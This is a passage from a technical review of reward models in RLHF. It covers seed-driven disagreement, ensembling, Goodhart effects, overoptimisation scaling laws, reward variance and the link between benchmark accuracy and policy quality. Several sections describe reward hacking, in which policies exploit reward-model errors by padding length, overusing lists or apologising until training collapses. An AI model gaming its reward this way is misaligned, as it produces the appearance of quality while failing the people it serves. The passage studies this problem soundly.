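In that example the two models learned from different features of the text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that models can diverge even when their training differs only by chance. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, on a large body of general text, using a different random seed for each. The seed set the copy's initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and checking whether a summary is faithful to a news article.

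The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on assistant answers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Across all sizes and tasks, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points.

The team then sampled new answers from a policy and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer, as in best-of-n selection. The table shows how often two of the largest models selected the same answer.

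| Answers to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% | 6% |

When choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time at every model size. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often. A developer who fine-tunes the same pretrained model several times will therefore underestimate how much the choice of reward model matters.

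Different winners need not be a problem if the top few answers are equally good. The team checked this by scoring each winner with the other reward models. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.2 points higher than an average summary. The gain was 2.0 points when measured by models with the same pretraining and 1.7 by models with different pretraining. The winner still scored much better than average on the other models, but about a quarter of the gain disappeared when the pretraining differed. That share was about the same with only two summaries to choose from.

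Some of the models' disagreement on the policy's answers may have already existed on the held-out pairs, where comparing accuracies would not reveal it. Two models that are each right on 71% of pairs could choose differently on up to 58% of them if their errors never overlapped.

The RLHF experiment is better evidence that changing the answers matters. The team trained a summarisation policy with PPO and, every 2,000 steps, had the reward models rank five of its answers to each prompt. The reward models' rankings agreed less as training went on. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak, and when the reward models had different pretraining.

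Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel some of their errors if the models make different ones, and it did in a test on summaries. A much larger reward model compared the highest-scoring of 64 summaries with ordinary samples. It preferred the selected summaries 85.3% of the time when one reward model scored them, 87.3% when the scores were averaged across five models with shared pretraining, and 90.0% when the five had different pretraining. All three figures may be too high because the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the models being tested.

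Averaging couldn't remove errors that all the models shared. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after RLHF against an average of five reward models. Summaries doubled in length, while policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. The individual models also gave high scores to these habits, so a developer watching for disagreement would have seen little cause for concern. Disagreement shows that at least one reward model is wrong, but all of them can be wrong when they agree.

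### A later ensemble study

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, reported a similar instability in a newer model. They trained Gemma 2B on about 50,000 preference pairs and attached ten separate output layers, each producing its own score. On each of four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for the same chosen answer averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point difference between two answers gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% when the scores are equal.

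Shifting both answers' scores by the same amount wouldn't change which one scores higher, so the team also checked the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. This difference also varied substantially, but the variance alone doesn't show how often the ten scores implied different choices. For example, a difference that varies between 4 and 8 always favours the same answer.

The study is also a weaker test than the T5 experiment. Its ten reward models share every weight except the 2,048 in each model's final layer, though Banerjee and colleagues call them independently trained. They trained these layers together for half a pass through the data and kept the rest of the network fixed. Some of the variation may be left over from each layer's random starting weights. The result supports the claim that a reward model's scores depend partly on chance, but it doesn't repeat the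 finding that models with equal held-out accuracy score a policy's answers differently.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

A reward model that does badly on familiar data seldom does well on unfamiliar data. Accuracy fell in every condition that LeVine and colleagues tried with translated text, and in all nine of Lin and colleagues' comparisons for both types of model. A developer who sees 58% accuracy on held-out pairs therefore has good reason to reject the model, after checking that the raters agreed often enough to make a higher score possible. One exception is the implicit models that Razin and colleagues trained on chat, which scored 64.6% on held-out pairs but 72.0% on maths and code, possibly because those subjects have clearer right answers.

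If 25 reward models all score close to 71%, the developer can't use those scores to choose between them. A larger test set would only measure more precisely a quantity on which they hardly differ. Pairs that two models order the same way don't help either, because both models are right or both are wrong. The developer needs labels for the pairs that the models order differently. In the T5 experiment, the largest models ordered between 14% and 22% of pairs of answers sampled from the policies differently.

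## Why can an accurate reward model still train a poor policy?

A test set samples pairs of answers without regard to the reward model's scores, whereas optimisation selects for high ones. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a wider search finds more of both kinds. Training therefore causes a distribution shift even if the prompts, the raters and the starting policy stay the same.

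### Rare errors that optimisation finds

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to every prompt are bad, and the reward model scores these above all the others but orders the rest perfectly. It gets a random pair wrong when exactly one of the two answers is bad, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of the time, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad, but the reward model scores them above all the others. Best-of-n then returns a bad answer whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 15% for best-of-16, 47% for best-of-64 and 92% for best-of-256. If bad answers were ten times rarer, the reward model's accuracy would be 99.8%, but best-of-1,024 would still return a bad answer 64% of the time.

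The problem would barely change held-out agreement. If raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, a perfect reward model agrees with them on 80% of pairs, and this one agrees on 78.8%. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is 2.5 points, which is larger than that difference.

RLHF also makes these bad answers more likely. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose the bad answers have a total starting probability of 1% and score 1, while all the others score about 0. The trained policy then writes a bad answer 7% of the time when β is 0.5, 60% when it is 0.2, and more than 99% when it is 0.1. A developer who lowered β in steps could see good results until shortly before the policy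 failed.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this, and training collapsed.

### When the error is only noise

The mildest kind of reward model error is independent noise, where each score is the answer's true reward plus a random error unrelated to the answer's quality. Choosing the answer with the highest score therefore means choosing partly for luck, just as the student with the best exam mark probably had a good day. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

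If the true rewards and the noise both follow normal distributions, the share of the gain in score that is real is

d = var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise))

With d at 0.5, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better than average.

The same d fixes the pairwise accuracy. The difference between two answers' scores and the difference between their true rewards have a correlation of √d. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so

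pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

Wen and colleagues left this relation as an integral and solved it numerically. The closed form follows from the standard result for correlated normals.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real (d) | True gain, relative to selecting on the true reward (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 81% |
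| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

The last column is less discouraging than the middle one because noise also spreads out the reward model's scores, which exaggerates the apparent gain. At 70% accuracy, best-of-16 raises the average score by 3.0 standard deviations of the true reward. The true reward rises by only 1.04 standard deviations, but selecting on it directly would have raised it by only 1.77.

Accuracy in this formula means agreement with the true reward, not with raters' labels. If errors in the test labels have lowered a reward model's measured agreement to 70%, its d is higher than 0.35.

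Under these assumptions, more optimisation never hurts, because the expected true reward always rises with the score. But best-of-256 against the reward model in the rare-error example nearly always returns a bad answer, even though that model has 98% accuracy, which looks very safe under the formula, with a d of 0.996. The formula assumes normal noise, which affects good and bad answers alike, whereas all of that model's errors put bad answers at the top.

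Wen and colleagues looked for such departures in trained reward models. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each copy in turn as the gold reward model, whose scores counted as the truth, and the others as imperfect proxies. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,280 answers per prompt.

Several of these combinations fell far from the predicted curve. When the gold model was the copy trained on unaltered labels, the gold score hardly dropped as n grew, as the noise model predicts. When it was a copy trained with 15% of labels reversed, the gold score eventually declined for nearly every proxy. Some combinations with similar accuracy differed greatly in this respect. A developer can use the table to estimate the loss from noise, but can't tell from the accuracy figure whether noise is the only problem.

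### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much the location of the errors matters. They rank a policy's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the reward model puts the same range of scores on them in a different order. For a given β, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy then doesn't depend on which answers the reward model misorders. Only the true reward does:

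average true quality = average of (true quality of the answer with score u), weighted by e^(u/β)

Because of the exponential weight, answers near the top count for far more than the rest.

Two reward models can both get 75% of random pairs right and still train policies of different quality. Suppose one model reverses the order of the better half of the answers, the other reverses the worse half, and both order all other pairs correctly. With β at 0.1, the calculated KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.3 nats for both trained policies. The policy trained on the model that misorders the worse half would beat the starting policy about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the other policy.

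Weaker penalties widen the gap. As β approaches zero, the first win rate approaches 100%, while the second peaks at about 63% and then falls towards 50%, the win rate with no training.

Zhang and colleagues also found that correctly ranking just the top 10% of answers brings the win rate close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence. A reward model that ranked the top 10% correctly and reversed the order of the rest would be right on only 19% of random pairs. These results assume that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so they don't cover reward models that overrate one style.

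The team's training experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 wrote a grading rubric for each prompt and refined it by looking for differences between two answers. Those answers came either from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or from a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). A language model then used the rubrics to score the policy during training. On health questions, the policy beat a fixed opponent 22.4% of the time with rubrics based on the good answers and 26.5% with rubrics based on the better ones. The win rate was also higher with the better answers on finance questions, by about 3 points, and on two sets of general prompts, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. All four gains are in the predicted direction, but gains this small on about 1,000 prompts are only mild evidence.

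Whether a KL penalty gives any protection depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as normal noise, from heavy-tailed ones, where extreme values are much more common. With heavy tails, a policy can give answers that the reward model overrates by a huge amount t, with a probability of about c/t. This raises its average score by about c. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, because such answers were not very rare under the original policy. The policy's other answers don't change, so it gets a high score with almost no penalty and no real improvement.

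By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two public reward models. On 16,000 answers from Llama 7B Chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model looked close to normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. If a policy wrote the best of these 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. These results are reassuring about meaningless text, but 16,000 ordinary answers would probably not include an error that occurs once in a million. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

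### What low error can guarantee

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines how a reward model's error relates to a policy's regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. A sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, cites the paper for the point that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation.

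In a simplified case, a sufficiently accurate reward model does lead to a good policy. Suppose there is one prompt with a finite list of possible answers, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the test distribution gives every answer a probability of at least p. If the reward model's average error is ε, its error on any single answer can't exceed ε/p, since a larger error would push the average above ε. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer therefore has a regret of at most 2ε/p. For any fixed p, a small enough ε makes this bound as small as desired.

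Suppose ε is fixed at 0.01 before the distribution is chosen. If the worst possible answer has a probability of 1% or less, the reward model can give it the top score and score every other answer correctly. The average error stays within 0.01, but a policy that maximizes this score gives the worst answer every time.

The guarantee has little practical value for language models because it requires the test distribution to cover every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²³⁴ answers of 50 tokens, which makes p too small for any achievable error to satisfy the bound. The negative result shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but experiments are needed to measure how often ordinary training produces one.

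### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's gold score throughout.

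The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score generally went on rising. Writing k for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold gain = k(a − bk)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = k(a − b ln k)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for best-of-64. The first curve peaks at k = a/2b and returns to zero at k = a/b, so a developer who goes to four times the KL divergence at the peak loses the entire gain. The team chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

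Gao and colleagues interpret *a* as reflecting regressional Goodhart and *b* as reflecting mainly extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data, such as heavily padded ones. Noise alone can't explain the observed decline in the gold score, because under the noise model that score would keep rising.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

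The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. The team warns that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

Another result from the paper supports held-out testing. Proxies with the same validation loss reached similar gold scores at n = 1,000, whether they were large and trained on little data or small and trained on more. The paper calls this weak evidence. The result also concerns validation loss rather than accuracy, and all the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they may have shared many of their errors.

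*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall during training. It represents all possible policies as points inside a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy as two arrows pointing in somewhat different directions. Moving along the proxy's arrow also increases the true reward, as long as the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees. But when training reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. This is less likely with a more faithful proxy, because the angle between the arrows is smaller.

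Later experiments have reproduced overoptimisation under more realistic conditions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used public models and reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between raters. The reward models had validation accuracies of 60% to 75%, similar to those in published work, and optimising against a single reward model still led to overoptimisation.

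Coste and colleagues also tried combining five reward models trained with different random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Combining models does not remove errors that they all share, such as overrating answers formatted as lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues found.

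Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning curve above also fits those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n overoptimises at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed.

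Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the outcome depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards, and a policy learns about them from M comparisons. They proved that the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

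where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the policy's KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, raising K alone can't bring further gains, because the data hold too little information about which answers are best. The developer should therefore let K grow roughly in line with the logarithm of M.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of answers at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score, testing up to 8,192 answers. This peak followed a straight line in √(ln M) very closely. For the smallest proxy, that line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 99.0% for a line in ln M. The last two lines to fit well, √(ln M) and ln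 M, are too close for that proxy's data to determine the exact form. The rule also held when the gold model's labels were noisy enough that a third of them changed.

This growth is slow, since √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000, and doubling the data from there adds less than 0.1. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or actual reinforcement learning, which they approximated by reweighting a fixed set of sampled answers.

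### Slow training under a perfectly accurate reward model

In all these cases the policy goes wrong because the reward model ranks some answers wrongly. A policy can also learn badly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. Razin and colleagues traced this problem to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write.

Algorithms such as PPO belong to a family called policy gradient methods. In a simple version, each step changes an answer's tendency to appear in proportion to

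probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad answer the other half. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the push towards the good answer is its probability times its score above the average, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another reward model scores them 0.505 and 0.495, the push is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second trains the policy a hundred times more slowly.

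Normalising the scores would fix this example, but not one where the reward model gives widely spread scores to answers the policy rarely writes and similar scores to the ones it usually writes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also amplifies the noise in each training step, and in preliminary experiments Razin and colleagues found that it didn't change their results.

The first of three theorems gives a minimum for the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. The theorem applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own scores.

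According to the second theorem, for every starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model can misorder nearly all the answers as long as it scores one good answer much higher than the rest. According to the third theorem, the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. One model might give widely spread scores to the answers policy A tends to write and similar scores to those of policy B, while another does the opposite.

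The first theorem covers ordinary language models, but the other two assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. All three assume very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates its gradients from samples. The second theorem also shows only that such reward models exist, which leaves open the practical question of how much the variance differs between realistic ones.

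The team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small public language model, with several reward models. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, each with a different mix of on-policy pairs, written by the starting policy, and off-policy pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but with smaller gaps between scores. The team put all the scores on the same scale before comparing them.

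| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy prompts | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy prompts | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy prompts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
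| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary test can be misleading. Of the five trained reward models, the one trained only on off-policy pairs had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs and the lowest on the policy's own answers.

Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

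These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one has a large influence on them. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in the same order. The rankings differ only when the artificial model is included, because the team built it to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The experiment confirms that low variance can slow training, but it can't show how often variance would change a developer's choice between ordinary reward models with the same on-policy accuracy.

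A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The reward model that raised the true reward the most differed between policies and was not always the most accurate one. High variance didn't guarantee a large gain in true reward either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

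Razin and colleagues still think accuracy matters, because it helps to protect against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. When they trained for longer, the true reward under the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner than under ArmoRM and could start to fall. Their result matters most for short training runs, which are common in practice. It doesn't apply to best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

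### Errors that speed training up

Some scoring errors can even help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed how policy gradient training moves probability between answers. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer (true reward 0.5) 60% of the time, a poor one (0) 39% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.31. By the formula above, the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114, and the push towards the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069. Training on the true reward therefore mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely, and Shang and colleagues proved that the policy can stay stuck on such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

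If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0, the average score drops to 0.01, and only the excellent answer gets a positive push. But this reward model scores the two answers equally in 96% of the pairs that differ in quality, so it would fail an accuracy test on the policy's own answers.

Other errors are harmless. A wrong score usually makes no difference if it is below the policy's current average, unless the answer is in fact among the best. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes usually make no difference either, but for long training runs the probability of those answers has to be extremely small, because the bound that Shang and colleagues proved weakens exponentially with training time. Bad answers that start at a probability of 1%, as in the rare-error example, may not be rare enough.

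Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. When training uses sampled answers, the helpful error also slows learning. A policy that writes the excellent answer 1% of the time and samples eight answers per prompt will include it in only 8% of batches. In the other 92%, every answer scores 0 and the policy learns nothing.

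## How well does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

An accurate reward model can train a poor policy, but we can't tell from theory how often this happens. To find out, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, optimise the same initial policy against each one, and compare the resulting policies. With reinforcement learning, testing each reward model requires a full policy training run, so these studies often compare only a handful.

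Most studies report a correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the trained model's quality, on a scale from −1 to 1. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and a Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings match. A developer who hopes to choose reward models by accuracy wants a correlation close to 1.

### Choosing among a policy's answers

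Accuracy predicts results best when the policy's weights stay fixed and the reward model only selects among its answers. Wen and colleagues tested this with their ten copies of Llama 3, trained on different shares of reversed labels. For each of the 90 pairings of a gold model and a proxy, the team measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

share of gain = (gold score with the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − starting gold score)

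A value of 1 means that optimising against the proxy worked as well as optimising against the gold model, and 0 means that it produced no improvement.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO. Kendall's τ, also reported, is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the chance that two rankings order a random pair of items the same way. Of two randomly chosen pairings, the one with the more accurate proxy had the better result about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% under PPO. But results varied widely among proxies of similar accuracy.

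The team also checked how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate proxy. For each gold model, they ranked the nine results and took 1/rank for the most accurate proxy, then averaged these values across gold models. Always getting the best result would score 1. Choosing by accuracy scored 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, while choosing at random would score 0.31.

These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts the trained model's quality. The ten reward models share a base model and a training method, and differ only in label noise. More noise both lowers a reward model's accuracy and makes it a worse guide for training, so accuracy and the trained model's quality are bound to move together. The reward models a developer chooses between in practice also differ in their base models, training data and raters, and two with the same accuracy may make quite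 different mistakes. The 90 pairings also come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

Malik and colleagues compared a far more varied set of 113 reward models. Each model chose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They then scored the chosen answers on seven public tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2, the team's own benchmark, had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average scores on the seven tests. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models share a base model or training data.

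The 0.87 is partly due to testing on a policy with plenty of room for improvement. The team had also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these answered so many questions correctly that it mattered little which of the 16 answers a reward model picked.

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results better when the test prompts resemble the prompts the model is used on. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with results on maths prompts. Accuracy on coding pairs correlated at only 0.24 with those results, though it predicted results on coding prompts well (0.72). Malik and colleagues likewise found that the maths part of their benchmark predicted maths and coding results especially well.

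Two benchmarks from 2026 extend the finding to specialised uses. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested reward models on counselling conversations spanning six sessions, and report a positive correlation between accuracy and dialogue quality after best-of-n selection. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its accuracies predict both best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference do. The policies in that study were graded on the same personal requirements that underlie the test pairs, which should make the test a good predictor of the grades. A developer who knows what users want can copy this design.

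### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues found a much less clear relationship between accuracy and quality with reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train the same Tulu policy against each of 17 of their reward models, then averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1. The Tulu developers had also trained a version with DPO, on the same preference data that many of the reward models used, and it averaged 60.3.

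| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage and prompts, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

"Lineage" here means the language model that a reward model started from. The first three groups started from versions of Tulu, as the policy did, and the last group started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

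Guessing earns about 25% on this benchmark. At the low end of the table, the policy's score rises with the reward model's accuracy, as one would hope. A reward model at 6%, which nearly always preferred a wrong answer, lowered the policy's score to 38.0, while one at 22% left it almost unchanged at 54.2. At 41% the policy gained about 2 points, and every matched reward model at 50% or above added between 5 and 7.

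Above that level, higher accuracy did not lead to better policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5%, and the matched reward model with the highest score, 68.5%, produced a policy that was 0.9 points worse. Malik and colleagues say this agrees with *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024), in which reward models that differed on accuracy benchmarks did similarly well in PPO.

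The three reward models built on Llama Instruct are the most worrying. They had the highest accuracies of all 17 and were also the best at choosing among 16 answers from the policy being trained, yet PPO against them barely improved that policy. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty.

The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they differ only in their later training. The good best-of-16 results suggest that these reward models could judge the policy's ordinary answers. They might have had low reward variance on those answers, which would slow training, or they might have overrated answers that only appeared as PPO changed the policy. Three reward models from one other lineage are also a small sample for a general rule.

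The same experiment supports opposite conclusions depending on which reward models one includes. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores of the 17 models.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except those trained on reversed labels | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine good, matched ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

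The correlation of 0.72 depends on three reward models that no developer would use. Without them, the correlation is just as strong but negative, because the mismatched models cluster at the top of the accuracy range and produced the weaker policies. Among the nine good, matched models, the correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49. It could easily be zero, so these results don't show that higher accuracy makes policies worse.

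A different accuracy benchmark wouldn't have helped. The team scored the same 17 reward models on four other measures, including the original RewardBench, and each measure's correlation with RewardBench 2 was between 0.89 and 0.97. The mismatched models scored highly on all four.

### Human votes on the finished policies

All the results so far depend on automatic grading. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead. They chose nine popular reward models, mostly from the upper part of the RewardBench ranking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, they paired the reward model's top-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with another picked at random, as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's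 pairs.

The team put the nine policies on the comparison website Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days on these policies and a few unmodified models. The team then compared the resulting ratings with dozens of measurements of the reward models. The best predictor was plain pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier comparisons by Arena visitors, which had a reported correlation of 0.77 with the ratings.

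Nine points can't pin down a correlation very precisely. The usual method converts r to a quantity whose margin of error depends only on the number of points:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a 95% margin of 1.96/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the margin is 0.80. Converting the ends back to correlations gives an interval from 0.22 to 0.95. The true correlation could be almost as strong as the one in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment, or too weak to be of much use. Even this interval is optimistic, because 0.77 is among the highest of dozens of noisy estimates, and the highest estimates tend to be too high.

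The individual scores show that the correlation between accuracy and policy quality depends largely on two of the nine reward models. Across all nine, overall accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena ratings of the trained policies. Athene 70B and Athene 8B had the highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation is 0.28.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena rating of its policy |
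|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

The untrained Llama had a rating of 1178, and each rating has a margin of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement. The best policy was rated 44 points above the worst, which means it would win about 56% of decided votes between the two.

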